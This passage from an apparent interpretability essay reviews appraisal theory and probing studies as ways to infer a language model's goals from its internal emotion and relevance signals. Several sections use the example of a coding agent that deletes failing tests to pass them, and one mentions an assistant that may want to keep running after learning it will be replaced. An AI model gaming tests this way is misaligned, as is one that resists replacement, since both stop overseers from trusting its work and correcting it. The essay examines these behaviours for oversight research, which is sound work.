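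de Melo and colleagues also tested whether people were using the appraisals behind the expressions. They asked 926 people to imagine playing one round, and some of them read a sentence such as "I do not like this outcome and I blame myself for it" instead of seeing a regretful face. When Ethan had exploited them and showed no reaction, people rated his chance of cooperating next at 3.2 on a seven-point scale. The regretful face raised this to 4.6 and the sentence raised it to 5.0. A smile after exploitation, however, changed nothing. People may have already assumed that someone who exploited them was pleased about it, in which case the smile added no information, although the ratings may also have been too low to fall much further.

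These experiments show that people reason backwards from appraisals, but not that their conclusions are correct. Ethan had no goals, and both versions of him followed the same rule, so anyone who concluded that one was more cooperative by nature was wrong. *A Bayesian Model of Mind Reading from Decisions and Emotions* (Terada, de Melo and colleagues, 2025) proposes a formal account of how players combine each other's choices and expressions in this game.

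### Desires are easier to recover than beliefs

In *Rational Inference of Beliefs and Desires From Emotional Expressions*, Wu, Baker and colleagues (2018) asked people to infer what someone wanted and what she believed at the same time. In their first story, Grace hears that a plane has crashed on a route her coworker John often flies. She wants him either to live or to die, and believes either that he was on that plane or that he was on a safe one. Participants learned whether John had survived, saw a photograph of Grace's reaction, and rated the four possible combinations of belief and desire.

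The 52 people in this experiment correctly inferred Grace's desire in all eight versions of the story, but they identified the correct combination of desire and belief in only two. Another 57 people also saw Grace's face before she learned what had happened to John, and they rated the correct combination highest in all eight. If Grace looks pleased at first and upset afterwards, she must have expected something else. Wu and Schulz (2017), in *Inferring Beliefs and Desires From Emotional Reactions to Anticipated and Observed Events*, found a similar gap in children aged about five, who could tell from an unchanging expression what a character wanted but couldn't consistently tell what she believed.

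This is encouraging for anyone mainly interested in goals. It also suggests taking two readings from a language model, one when it predicts an outcome and another when the outcome arrives. The change between them would help show what the model had expected.

The results for the second story are less encouraging. Grace finds some white powder, which she believes is either poison or sugar, and puts it in John's coffee. In some versions, this was a strange thing to do given her belief and desire. For example, she wanted John to live but thought the powder was poison, and she looked happy and surprised when he survived. Participants concluded that she had thought it was sugar. Even when they saw both of her reactions, they reliably rated the true combination of belief and desire highest in only one of the four strange cases. They assumed that people act sensibly given what they want and believe,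 and let this override the evidence of her face. Wu and colleagues point out that the assumption fails when someone acts under coercion or because of addiction.

The assumption that an agent must have wanted whatever it did can also fail for a coding agent, which may delete a test because its instructions require it to. An observer who starts from this assumption will have little chance to correct it using the evaluations.

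To test whether Bayes' rule describes these inferences, Wu and colleagues asked separate groups of people how plausible each combination of belief and desire was to begin with, how likely Grace would be to act as she did, and how likely each facial expression would be. They then multiplied these ratings. The results correlated with the participants' actual inferences at 0.95 or above in every main experiment. A version that ignored Grace's emotions correlated at only 0.09 to 0.53. Another model predicted the inferences directly from features of the event and the faces, without representing what Grace wanted or believed. Its typical correlation was 0.58 on versions of the story it hadn't been fitted to, compared with 0.96 for the Bayesian model.

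Such a close fit shows that people reason consistently from their assumptions about emotion, but not that those assumptions are true, because the likelihoods came from other participants, who presumably shared them. This is a serious gap for language models. People have a lifetime's experience of how others react when they get what they want, but nobody has comparable experience of how a model's activations change when something helps or hinders its goals.

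### Building the forward model

*Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind* (Houlihan, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2023) gives some idea of how much a forward model needs to contain. It studies "Split or Steal", a game from the British television show *Golden Balls* in which two players secretly choose whether to split or steal a pot of money. If both split, each gets half. If only one steals, that player gets everything, and if both steal, neither gets anything.

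The model starts from a player's choice and infers what the player probably wanted and expected. It allows for six preferences. Three are wanting money, not wanting to get more than the other player, and not wanting to get less. The other three are wanting the audience to form a certain impression of how strongly the player holds each of those preferences. The model then compares the outcome with what the player wanted, what the player expected, and what would have happened if either player had chosen differently. It uses these appraisals to predict 20 emotions, such as envy, relief and guilt.

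Houlihan and colleagues fitted the last step to the judgments of 554 people who predicted how players would feel. They then tested the model on predictions that 1,512 other people made about 20 players, each shown with a photograph and a short description such as "software engineer at Google".

| Version of the model | Agreement with people's predictions | Agreement on how each player differs from a typical one |
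|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.85 | 0.44 |
| Does not infer preferences from the player's choice | 0.76 | 0.09 |
| Players care only about money | 0.66 | 0.12 |

Perfect agreement would be 1. The simpler models are only slightly worse than the full one in the first column, but they are nearly useless in the second. A forward model can evidently predict emotions quite well on average while containing almost no information about how one person's wants differ from another's, which reverse appraisal needs. Anyone who builds a forward model for a language model should therefore check whether it predicts how evaluations differ between goals, not just how well it fits overall.

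As with Wu and colleagues, the model had to match what observers expected players to feel. Nobody measured what real players felt.

### What the evaluations can leave open

The coding example assumed that we knew what the agent believed. But an agent that wants correct code might think that the failed test is faulty, and so evaluate its deletion as good. That suspicion would be reasonable, since the tests in *ImpossibleBench* did contradict the specification. Suppose that an agent that wants correct code has a 50% chance of thinking that each test is faulty. The probability that the probe reads "good" for the deletion is then 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5, and the probability that it reads "bad" for the new test is also 0.5. The two readings together have a probability of 0.25 instead of 0.04. The odds in favour of "passing tests" fall from 16 to 1 to about 2.6 to 1, and its probability falls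 from 0.94 to 0.72. Finding out what the agent thinks of the tests would probably help more than building a better probe.

The example also assumed that the agent has only one goal. In "Split or Steal", observers expected players who split the pot and took half to feel about as much joy as players who stole it and got twice as much. This makes sense if players care about fairness or their reputation as well as money, but would be puzzling if they wanted only money.

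A coding agent could have mixed motives too. Let it give a weight of 0.6 to passing tests and 0.4 to correct code. Deleting a failed test is worth 1 unit to the first goal and costs *k* units to the second, where *k* measures how serious the hidden bug is. The agent's overall evaluation is

0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × *k*

which is positive whenever *k* is below 1.5. If all the bugs in an experiment are minor, this agent's evaluations will have the same signs as those of an agent that cares only about passing, and more readings will just make us more confident in the wrong answer. If the bugs vary in seriousness, we can look for the point at which the evaluation changes from good to bad, and work out the weights from that.

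Some events are good or bad for nearly every goal. More time, more computing power and wider access to files would help an agent both to pass its tests and to write correct code, so a positive evaluation of them doesn't favor either goal over the other. The same is true of its negative evaluation of the server outage. If "acquire computing power" is also a candidate goal, a positive evaluation of extra computing power can produce a false alarm, because it will seem to support that goal even when the agent only needs the power for its task. A better test is how the agent evaluates extra computing power that it can't use for the task.

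It is also hard to tell whether an agent cares about passing the tests as an end or only as a means to getting correct code accepted. To find out, we would need an event that makes the tests irrelevant to acceptance, such as the user announcing that she will ignore the results and check the code herself. If passing was only a means, a failed test should now matter much less to the agent. Correct code might itself be a means to the user's approval, which would require a different event to test. We needn't trace every such link. The distinction has little effect on what the agent does while correct code passes the tests and incorrect code fails them, but a large effect when incorrect code can pass or correct code can fail.

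### Different rewards, identical errors

In reinforcement learning, one kind of ambiguity about what an agent wants has an exact mathematical form. Designers often give a learning agent extra rewards for making progress, such as reaching a subgoal or getting closer to its destination. This is called reward shaping. It can go wrong if the agent finds a way to collect the extra rewards without finishing the task. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* that the best way to act stays the same if the extra reward for moving from state *s* to state *s*′ has the form

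*F*(*s*, *s*′) = *γΦ*(*s*′) − *Φ*(*s*)

where *γ* is again the discount and *Φ*, the potential, is any function that assigns a number to each state. The agent receives a bonus when it enters a state with high potential and pays it back when it leaves. Apart from rescaling the rewards, this is the only kind of change that is safe in every environment.

To see what shaping does to the value of a state, add up the discounted extra rewards from *s*₀ onward:

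[*γΦ*(*s*₁) − *Φ*(*s*₀)] + *γ*[*γΦ*(*s*₂) − *Φ*(*s*₁)] + … = −*Φ*(*s*₀)

Each potential after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they all cancel, provided the potential is zero where the task ends. If a state's value without shaping is *v*(*s*), its value with shaping is therefore *v*(*s*) − *Φ*(*s*).

The temporal-difference error does not change. With the new rewards and the new values, it is

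[*r* + *γΦ*(*s*′) − *Φ*(*s*)] + *γ*[*v*(*s*′) − *Φ*(*s*′)] − [*v*(*s*) − *Φ*(*s*)] = *r* + *γv*(*s*′) − *v*(*s*) = *δ*

This calculation assumes that the agent has already learned the correct values. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora proved a related result about the learning process. An agent that receives the extra rewards makes the same updates throughout as an agent that doesn't receive them but starts with the potential added to its value estimates.

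In an invented example, two coding agents each have a 50% chance of passing their tests. If the tests pass, a reviewer has an 80% chance of accepting the code. If they fail, the task ends with no reward. Agent A gets 10 points when the reviewer accepts its code. Agent B has the same reward plus shaping, with a potential of 6 once the tests have passed and 0 otherwise. There is no discount.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
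|---|---|---|
| Reward when the tests pass | 0 | 6 |
| Reward when the reviewer accepts the code | 10 | 4 |
| Reward when the reviewer rejects the code | 0 | −6 |
| State value at the start | 4 | 4 |
| State value once the tests have passed | 8 | 2 |
| Error when the tests pass | +4 | +4 |
| Error when the reviewer accepts the code | +2 | +2 |
| Error when the reviewer rejects the code | −8 | −8 |

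A researcher who measured only the errors couldn't tell these agents apart. One who measured only the state values might think the agents had opposite goals, because when the tests pass, A's state value doubles and B's halves. Passing is a good outcome for B too, but B has already collected 6 points and has fewer left to collect. A drop in state value therefore doesn't necessarily mean that something has gone wrong.

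A and B have the same goals, because they would make the same choices even if circumstances changed. B always gives back the 6 points at the next step, so if passing the tests no longer led to acceptance, B would have no more reason to pass them than A. If B could keep the 6 points, passing the tests would be worth something to it in its own right. The errors would then reveal the difference, because B's error when the tests passed would be +7 instead of +4.

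Whether ambiguity about a goal matters depends on what we want to know. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) catalogues which changes to a reward leave various quantities unchanged, so researchers can check whether the ambiguity in their data is a problem for their purpose. It also cites findings that combining an agent's behaviour across several tasks narrows down its reward. Evaluations from several tasks might narrow down a language model's goals in the same way, but only if the candidate goals conflict in some of those tasks.

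## What models represent about the emotions of people in text

Reverse appraisal works only if a model computes appraisals. The most direct evidence that language models do this concerns the people they read about rather than the models themselves. People can report how they appraised an event, so researchers can check a probe's output against those reports, but they have no comparable check for a coding agent whose test has just failed.

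### Probing for people's appraisals

Tak and colleagues used a public dataset of about 6,800 short descriptions of real events. Each writer described an event that had made them feel one of 13 emotions, then rated it on 23 appraisals from 1 to 5. The writer of "I baked a delicious strawberry cobbler" felt pride and rated the event 5 for pleasantness and 1 for other-agency, the extent to which someone else was responsible. The writer of "A housemate came at me with a knife" felt fear and rated the event 1 for pleasantness and 5 for other-agency.

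They gave these descriptions to ten open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters and asked each model to name the writer's emotion. The models chose the right label at least about 40% of the time. Other people who read the descriptions get about 50% right, and guessing would get about 7%.

The rest of the analysis used only the descriptions that each model had labelled correctly, at least 2,700 per model. This makes sense for studying how a model reaches a right answer, but it probably removes the most informative cases about goals. If someone felt relieved to lose a job and a model answers "sadness", the model has missed what that person wanted, and the analysis excludes the example. The remaining examples will tend to be events that most people react to in the same way, which a model can label without working out what the person wanted.

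Linear probes for emotion improved up to the middle layers of each model and then levelled off, which in Llama 3.2 1B happened at layer 10 of 16. To test whether the model used this information, Tak and colleagues copied activations from one description into the model's processing of another. In Llama 3.2 1B, copying the output of the attention units (the parts that gather information from earlier words) often transferred the first description's emotion, but only around layers 9 to 11. When the task was to name the first word of the description, the last layers mattered most. The middle layers therefore seem to do something specific to working out the emotion.

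Tak and colleagues trained a separate probe to predict each of the writers' appraisal ratings. Three of these ratings, which the dataset calls goal-relatedness, goal support and own control, come close to goal relevance, goal congruence and one part of coping potential. The probes predicted the ratings poorly in the early layers of Llama 3.2 1B, and no appraisal's score rose much after layer 10. But Tak and colleagues do not discuss how the three goal-related probes compared with the others, and their main steering experiments used pleasantness, other-agency and predictability. An event can be pleasant and still work against someone's goals, as with the dieter's cake. The study is therefore better evidence that a small model encodes how pleasant an event was and who caused it than that it encodes what the event meant for someone's goals.

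### Comparing and steering the directions

If appraisal theory describes how the model works out emotions, the directions for appraisals and emotions should line up in predictable ways. People who report anger, for example, usually rate the event as unpleasant and as someone else's doing. Tak and colleagues compared the weights *v* of each appraisal probe with the weights *w* of each emotion probe using cosine similarity:

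similarity = (*v* · *w*) / (|*v*| |*w*|)

The cosine similarity of two directions is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are perpendicular, and −1 if they are opposite. The directions for pleasantness and other-agency aligned with those for the emotions roughly as appraisal theory predicts. The match was strongest in the early layers and had almost vanished by the last layer.

This is weaker support than it seems, because both sets of probes were trained on the same descriptions, in which anger and other-agency tend to occur together. A probe for other-agency can score well partly by detecting anger, and its weights will then resemble the anger probe's even if the model doesn't separately represent who was responsible. It is also odd that the match was strongest in the early layers, where the appraisal probes found the least.

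The steering experiments are more convincing. Because the appraisal directions overlap, pushing along one would also change others, so Tak and colleagues first removed the overlap. Suppose a model had only two activations, and the direction for pleasantness was (3, 1) and the direction for predictability was (0, 1). The researchers would steer with (3, 0), the part of pleasantness that doesn't overlap with predictability.

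At layer 9 of Llama 3.2 1B, the results mostly matched the theory:

| Change to the activations | Emotions that became more common |
|---|---|
| More pleasantness | joy, pride |
| Less pleasantness | sadness, guilt, anger |
| More other-agency | anger |
| Less other-agency | guilt |
| More pleasantness and less other-agency | pride, with no joy left |

The last row would be hard to explain if each direction stood for one emotion. Increasing pleasantness alone produced both joy and pride. Also reducing other people's responsibility produced pride rather than joy, which fits because we feel pride about good things we have done ourselves. The same interventions in early layers produced implausible changes, such as less joy after an increase in pleasantness, and in late layers they had very little effect.

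However, the experiments measured only which emotion the model named. They did not test whether a model pushed towards other-agency also became more likely to answer that someone else was to blame. Tak and colleagues acknowledge that the appraisals may only be correlated with the emotions, or that the emotions may come first. The order matters a lot for inferring goals. A model might represent that losing a job hinders what the writer wants, and infer from this that the writer is sad. Or it might associate job losses with sadness and sadness with unpleasantness, without representing what the writer wants.

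Shou and Guan (2026), in *Mechanistic Decoding of Cognitive Constructs in Large Language Models*, studied an appraisal that is closer to goal relevance. The jealousy people feel when someone outdoes them depends on how superior the other person is and on how central the activity is to the loser's identity. A keen chess player will probably envy a better player more than someone who plays once a year would. They had a language model write pairs of scenarios that differed in only one of these factors, and used the average difference in activations as that factor's direction. As a control, they did the same for whether the event happened on a Tuesday or a Thursday.

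In eight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, the direction for jealousy was roughly a combination of the directions for superiority and importance, and steering along these directions changed the models' judgments of jealousy. Shou and Guan describe superiority as the trigger and importance as a multiplier. In a weighted sum of the two, however, importance would add to jealousy even when nobody had outdone the person. Matched pairs are still an improvement on natural descriptions, because a probe for importance can't succeed just by detecting that the event was bad.

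### Typical reactions and particular people

Questionnaires can also test what models have learned about appraisals, but only through the models' answers. In *Investigating Large Language Models' Perception of Emotion Using Appraisal Theory*, Yongsatianchot, Ghanad Torshizi and Marsella (2023) gave three OpenAI models a clinical questionnaire about stressful situations that develop in stages. Nine of its scenarios involve a loss, such as a close friend moving away, and nine involve conflict, such as criticism from colleagues. People usually feel they have more control over the conflicts than the losses, and less control over both as things get worse.

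GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, lowered its ratings of control as the situations got worse, but gave similar ratings to losses and conflicts. No model reproduced the human pattern for whether the situation might improve by itself. The wording also mattered a lot. When GPT-4 answered all the questions at once instead of one at a time, its ratings of control over the conflicts rose over time instead of falling. These models are long out of date, but the study shows that a model can follow the typical course of a stressful event while missing differences between situations.

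Newer models do better on some of this. *Beyond Context to Cognitive Appraisal* (2025) tested reverse appraisal with models as the observers, telling them which emotion a person had shown and asking about the appraisals behind it. OpenAI's o3 rated events an average of 2 points more helpful to the person's goals when the person showed joy than when they showed anger. But Llama 3's ratings of who was accountable did not differ significantly between emotions.

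*CAREBench* (Sun, Gross and colleagues, 2026) is a harder test, built from 1,000 personal stories of about 95 words each. The writers explained in their own words how relevant the event was to them, whether it was what they wanted and how much control they had. Five other people then answered the same questions about each of 500 stories. The researchers also gave the stories to six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The stronger models matched or beat the human observers on some tasks, but did less well at explaining the appraisals. This last result should be treated with some caution, because the scores measured how closely a model's explanation resembled the human text, so a good explanation in different words could score badly.

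The more informative test used stories that the writer and an observer had appraised in opposite ways. Sun and colleagues replaced the writer's explanation with the observer's and checked whether a model's predictions changed to match. The models that predicted emotions best did not always respond most appropriately to this change, which suggests that some of them relied on associations between events and emotions. The models also failed to reproduce how much the observers' appraisals varied, even when the prompt described an observer's personality and background. The simplified models of "Split or Steal" had the same weakness, and it would make a model bad at inferring any one person's goals.

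### How to build an emotion vector

Sofroniew and colleagues started from emotion words instead of appraisals. They built 171 emotion vectors for Claude Sonnet 4.5, each a direction in the model's activations that they associate with one word, such as "happy", "calm" or "desperate".

First, they had the model write 12 stories on each of 100 topics for every emotion, which comes to 205,200 stories. They then fed these back into the model and averaged its activations over each story, leaving out the first 49 tokens because the emotion might not be clear yet. The vector for "desperate" is

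average activations over the "desperate" stories − average activations over the stories for all emotions

Finally, they removed anything that looked unrelated to emotion. They recorded the model's activations on emotionally neutral conversations, found the directions that accounted for half of the variation in those activations, and subtracted these directions from every emotion vector.

The vectors respond to more than emotional vocabulary. In one test, a user says they feel great after taking some Tylenol, their pain has gone, and they would like help getting more. When the researchers raised the dose from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams, the signal for "terrified" rose in the later layers, even though only one digit had changed and the user sounded just as cheerful. This looks a lot like an appraisal, because the signal depended on what the dose would do to the user. But nearly everyone would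 find such an overdose alarming, so the test doesn't show that the model took this user's own goals into account.

The way the vectors are built also limits what we can learn from them. Averaging 1,200 stories about desperate people keeps what the stories have in common and discards most of what differs, including what each character was desperate for. A reading of "desperate", like Ethan's smile, therefore has to be paired with the event behind it.

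Sofroniew and colleagues found that the vectors track the emotion relevant to the words being processed, not anyone's lasting mood. They also trained a separate probe to detect a character's emotion even when the character was hiding it or talking about something else. This probe did well on new examples of the same kind, but when they ran it on ordinary documents, the passages with the highest scores had little to do with emotion. If there is no lasting signal, researchers will have to probe the model when an event happens or when the model returns to it.

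### Valence, arousal and replications

Psychologists often describe emotions by their valence (how pleasant they are) and arousal (how intense or energetic). Sofroniew and colleagues looked for these dimensions using principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. The first component accounted for about 27% of the variation between the emotion vectors and ran from fear and panic to joy and optimism. It correlated with human ratings of valence at 0.81, and the second component correlated with ratings of arousal at 0.66. The researchers considered this an unsurprising sanity check because they expected much simpler language technology to show a similar pattern.

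Other researchers have since found much the same valence dimension in open models. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) followed the original method as closely as possible, using a base version of Google's Gemma 2 27B, which has not been trained to act as an assistant. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026) studied two smaller models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, and had each process stories written by both.

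| Model | Author of the stories | Correlation with valence | Correlation with arousal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Gemma 2 27B | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Apertus-8B | Apertus-8B | 0.72 | 0.17 |
| Apertus-8B | Gemma-4-E4B | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | Apertus-8B | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | Gemma-4-E4B | 0.83 | 0.41 |

The last four rows make the smaller models look somewhat better than they should, because they give the best result from any layer, whereas Hollowell chose the layer in advance. Valence still appears in every row. Arousal is much less reliable. In the smaller models, it depended heavily on which model had written the stories. In Gemma 2 27B, it became weak and unstable when Hollowell used only 27 emotions instead of 171, and it was absent from the second component in the early layers. Hollowell therefore doesn't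 count arousal as replicated.

These vectors all come from stories written by language models, which may portray emotions in stereotyped ways. In *Emotions Where Art Thou*, Reichman, Avsian and Heck (2025) found emotion directions in Llama and other open models using artificial sentences, then compared them with directions from eight sets of human writing, including Reddit comments, Hindi short stories and old German plays. The average cosine similarities were between 0.83 and 0.94, which is somewhat reassuring. But linear probes identified the emotion of individual human texts only 39% to 47% of the time, so directions that match well on average can still give unreliable readings of a single passage.

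A more serious problem is that much of this structure doesn't require the model to evaluate anything. A model first converts each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, which is the same wherever the token appears. When Hollowell rebuilt the emotion vectors from these embeddings alone, the correlation with valence was already 0.48, and the similarities between emotions closely resembled those in the layer used for the main analysis. "Afraid" and "scared", for example, had a cosine similarity of 0.96 because stories about frightened people use similar words. A human-like arrangement of emotion vectors is therefore weak evidence that a model appraises events. Tests like the Tylenol one are more useful because they change what an event implies while leaving the words almost the same.

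Hollowell also ran the vectors over 47,274 ordinary documents. Of the 171 vectors, 90 responded most strongly to a number, a punctuation mark, a space or a function word such as "the". Most of the passages where the "desperate" vector responded most strongly had no relevant emotional content, and one came from an engine patent. The vectors did generally pick out emotional passages, but a peak at one word means little. If the same is true of Claude, we should interpret the "desperate" signal in the summation task by its average over each stage of the work rather than word by word.

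### Human labels for a model's situation

Goldenberg and Gross accept that Claude seems to evaluate what is happening in a conversation, somewhat as people appraise events. But they object to treating a distinct, consistent pattern for each emotion as evidence of distinct emotional states, because the brain activity that accompanies fear in people varies between individuals and from one occasion to the next. This is one of their reasons for thinking that the vectors represent what emotion words mean.

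The embedding results fit this view, at least in how the vectors are arranged. But a model could evaluate events using fixed directions even if people don't. Steering with the "desperate" and "calm" vectors also changes how Claude behaves, so these directions do more than store the meanings of words.

Human labels can also mislead us about what a model is pursuing. Researchers chose the 171 emotion words before they looked inside the model, so whatever they find will have a human name. The "desperate" vector makes Claude more likely to produce words such as "urgent" and "bankrupt", which suit a person about to lose their home. A coding agent that keeps failing a test may activate the same vector because the two situations have something in common, such as repeated failure and few remaining options, but that doesn't mean the agent has anything comparable to lose. Some evaluations that matter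 to a model may also have no human name, and a search that starts from human emotion words could easily miss them.

Appraisal probes avoid some of this trouble because "this event helps a goal" could apply to any agent with goals. But Tak and colleagues trained their probes on people's ratings of their own lives. Suppose we used such a probe on an assistant that has just read that a newer model will replace it next week. The message resembles many stories about people losing their jobs, so the probe would probably indicate that the event was bad for the assistant's goals. We might conclude that the assistant wanted to keep running. But the probe could give the same reading if the assistant had no such goal and the model had only represented how a person would feel about being replaced.

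## Goal relevance: whether an event bears on a goal

The frost forecast matters to the gardener who wants tomatoes in her bed and to the rival who wants the bed empty, but not to a passer-by who doesn't care about the bed. Goal relevance has no sign, so good and bad news about a goal both score high, and the forecast gets the same score for the gardener and her rival. We could learn from a relevance signal that an agent's goal involves the tomatoes, but not whether the agent wants them to live.

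Relevance can differ from the absolute value of congruence when an event helps one goal and harms another. For example, the coding agent gives a weight of 0.6 to passing tests and 0.4 to correct code. If someone deletes a failed test that exposed a fairly serious bug (*k* = 1.5), the agent gains 0.6 on the first goal and loses 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.6 on the second, so its overall evaluation is zero. Adding the sizes of the two effects, ignoring their signs, gives 1.2. A researcher who looked only for good or bad evaluations would miss this event, even though it matters a lot to the agent.

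Relevance alone can distinguish between candidate goals. A bug that none of the tests cover is relevant to an agent whose goal is correct code, but not to one whose goal is only to pass the tests.

### What a relevance probe might detect instead

Goal relevance differs from surprise, though the two are easily confused because important events are often unexpected. If a coding agent wants a test to pass but expects it to fail, the failure still matters to its goal. A line of Finnish in the test log would be surprising but irrelevant to that goal.

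Researchers can at least calculate surprise from the model's own predictions. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) defines the surprise of a token as −log *P*, where *P* is the probability the model gave it, and excess surprise as the token's surprise minus the average expected under the model's predictions. If a model gives "passed" and "failed" a probability of 50% each, either word has 1 bit of surprise, which equals the average, so the excess is zero. If the model gave "failed" a probability of 1%, the word has 6.6 bits of surprise, nearly all of it excess. In EMA, relevance depends on utility, so both failures would be equally relevant. Zhang and colleagues include surprise in their definition of relevance, so a probe trained on that definition couldn't separate relevance from surprise.

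Sofroniew and colleagues recorded a case where surprise and goal relevance are hard to separate. A user asked Claude to look up a payment term in section 3 of an attached contract, but had attached nothing. The "surprised" vector barely responded to the request, then spiked in the model's reasoning on phrases about the missing file, such as "I don't see" and "There's no file". The researchers suggest that the vector may respond to violated assumptions in general. But the missing contract was also highly relevant, since the assistant couldn't find the payment term without it. A useful comparison would be a prompt where the user forgets the attachment but pastes section 3 into the message. The missing file would then be about as surprising but much less relevant.

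A relevance probe could also easily pick up arousal instead of relevance. *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (2026) describes emotion vectors that form a rough circle on a plane with valence and arousal as its axes. In Claude, "fulfilled" and "nostalgic" lie at the low-arousal end of the axis, and "outraged" lies at the high-arousal end. People feel fulfilled when they succeed at goals that matter greatly to them, but a probe that relied on arousal would score those events low. It would also score a user's string of exclamation marks high, whatever they were about.

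A probe for relevance may also pick up salience, or how much something stands out in the text. In a contract, a bold heading that changes nothing can be more salient than a footnote that voids the deal. *Before the Choice* (2026) shows how easily a probe's target can turn out to be stated in the prompt. The researchers wanted to test whether a model that chooses between two paths represents where the rejected path would have led. Before looking at any activations, they checked 300 trial problems and found that the answer always matched the smallest reward stated in the prompt. A probe could have scored perfectly by using that number alone, so they replaced the target with an intermediate step on the rejected path.

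Finally, an event may have high stakes for the user without bearing on the agent's current task. For example, a user who wants help with a spreadsheet formula might mention that he has stopped taking his heart medicine, which matters enormously to him but is irrelevant to the formula. Conversely, a failed test in a toy game harms nobody but may be all that matters to an agent that wants to pass. The medicine example is hard to classify because developers train assistants to care about users' welfare, so the user's remark may well bear on another of the assistant's goals.

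### The goal-swap test

One way to rule out these alternatives is to keep the event fixed and change only the agent's goal. For example, an agent could be in a grid that contains a key and a locked door. In one version the agent has to reach a square behind the door, and in the other it has to reach a square on its own side. The key, its location and the words used to describe it are the same in both versions.

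| Signal at the key | Goal behind the door (key needed) | Goal on the agent's side (key useless) |
|---|---|---|
| Goal relevance | high | low |
| Salience | high | high |

Arghal and colleagues ran something close to this test on GPT-OSS-20B's behaviour. The model saw each grid as rows of text symbols, with letters for itself, the goal, the key and the door, and chose one move at a time. When a locked door blocked the way, it picked up the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs, and 98.7% of its moves were optimal. Without the door, it picked up the key in 17% of runs. So its behaviour depended strongly, but not completely, on whether the key was useful.

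A third grid had two equally short routes to the goal, with a useless key on one of them. The agent picked up the key in 67% of runs. It also reached the goal less often than in the same grid without the key (71% versus 76%). Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that the instructions did not fully override this association.

The researchers removed the door instead of moving the goal, so this is not quite a goal-swap test, and a probe could tell the two grids apart by detecting the letter D. More importantly, they ran their probes only on simpler grids without keys or doors, so nobody knows whether the model's activations marked the key differently when it was needed.

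### What the grid-world probes found

On the simpler grids, Arghal and colleagues trained probes to identify the contents of each square from a few of the model's activations. On 11-by-11 grids, a linear probe was right about 39% of the time and a small neural network 76%, which suggests that the model doesn't encode the map in a simple linear form. The neural network probe correctly labelled 83% to 99% of goal squares, depending on the size of the grid, but it often labelled neighbouring squares as the goal too. When it had to pick a single square, it was off by less than two steps on average, even on 15-by-15 grids.

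They also trained probes to recover the distance to the goal and the agent's next moves, and compared the model's activations before and after it reasoned about what to do.

| What the probe recovered | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Contents of each square | 75% correct | 60% correct |
| Next move (chance is 25%) | 41.5% correct | 66.5% correct |
| Distance to the goal | wrong by 3.2 steps on average | wrong by 2.7 steps on average |

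Longer plans were much harder to decode. The best probe predicted the first five moves all correctly only 7.3% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for guessing. Arghal and colleagues think reasoning shifts the model's activations from representing the overall layout towards representing the next step. If they are right, the timing of a probe may matter as much as the variable it targets.

On average, 82.5% of the agent's moves were optimal on the map that the probe recovered, as were 58% of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many failures came from an imprecise picture of the grid rather than from a lack of goal-directedness. This is plausible, but more of the agent's moves, about 87%, were optimal on the real grid. Most of the moves that looked wrong on the recovered map were optimal on the real grid, so the probe's map must often have been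 less accurate than the model's.

The researchers copied in activations from a run in which the agent or the goal was somewhere else, to test whether this would change the agent's move. Copying a single layer never changed the move in 456 attempts, but copying all the layers at once could. The model evidently uses information about where the agent and the goal are, but that information isn't confined to any one of the layers tested.

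All of this is evidence that the model represents a goal, but the prompt had named the goal square, so a probe that finds it has found a description of the grid. To represent relevance, the model would also have to encode which things help or hinder the agent in reaching that square, such as a key it needs.

### The same picture with a different question

The closest thing to a passed goal-swap test comes from models that process both images and text. In *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models*, Song, Lepori and Pavlick (2026) showed two such models simple pictures of coloured shapes, each preceded by a question, such as which shape is above the green square. They trained probes on each shape's activations to predict whether it was the one the question asked about.

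Probe accuracy was no better than chance in the early layers and peaked in the middle to late ones. When the researchers removed the question or replaced it with a description of the shapes, accuracy stayed at chance in every layer. The question names only the green square, and the probes have to distinguish between two other shapes, so a shape being mentioned can't explain why the probes succeed with the original question.

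Steering showed that the models use this signal. Song and colleagues took the average difference between a shape's activations when it was relevant and when it wasn't, and added this direction to the activations of other shapes. When they asked how many green shapes a picture contained and added the direction to a blue cross, the model counted two instead of one. Steering changed about 60% of the correct answers in the counting task and nearly all of them in the other two tasks. The same directions worked on photographs, and most also worked on tasks other than the one they came from.

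This signal changes with the goal while the picture stays the same, and it affects the answer. But the "goal" is the user's question, so the signal could just mark what the question is about. In *How do Large Language Models Understand Relevance?*, Liu and Mao (2025) traced a similar process in language models judging whether a document answers a search query. They found that early layers extract information about the query and document, middle layers compute relevance, and certain components in later layers produce the judgment. Any model that can answer questions needs to compute this kind of relevance, whether or not it pursues goals of its own.

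### High stakes, but for whom?

Some of the most accurate probes for something like relevance detect high-stakes conversations, in which a model's output could have serious consequences. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues trained these probes on the activations of Llama 3.3 70B in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), using about 8,000 short texts written by GPT-4o. On six other datasets, including medical notes and real conversations with assistants, the best probe scored a random high-stakes example higher than a random low-stakes one about 92% of the time.

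The labels also came from GPT-4o, which rated how high-stakes each situation was from 1 to 10. The researchers kept ratings of 1 to 3 as low and 8 to 10 as high, and discarded the rest. People who rated a sample of the texts agreed with these labels 87% of the time, more often than they agreed with each other. But the instructions to GPT-4o didn't include the goals of the model under study. The labels would therefore stay the same if those goals changed, and a probe that reproduced them perfectly would fail the goal-swap test.

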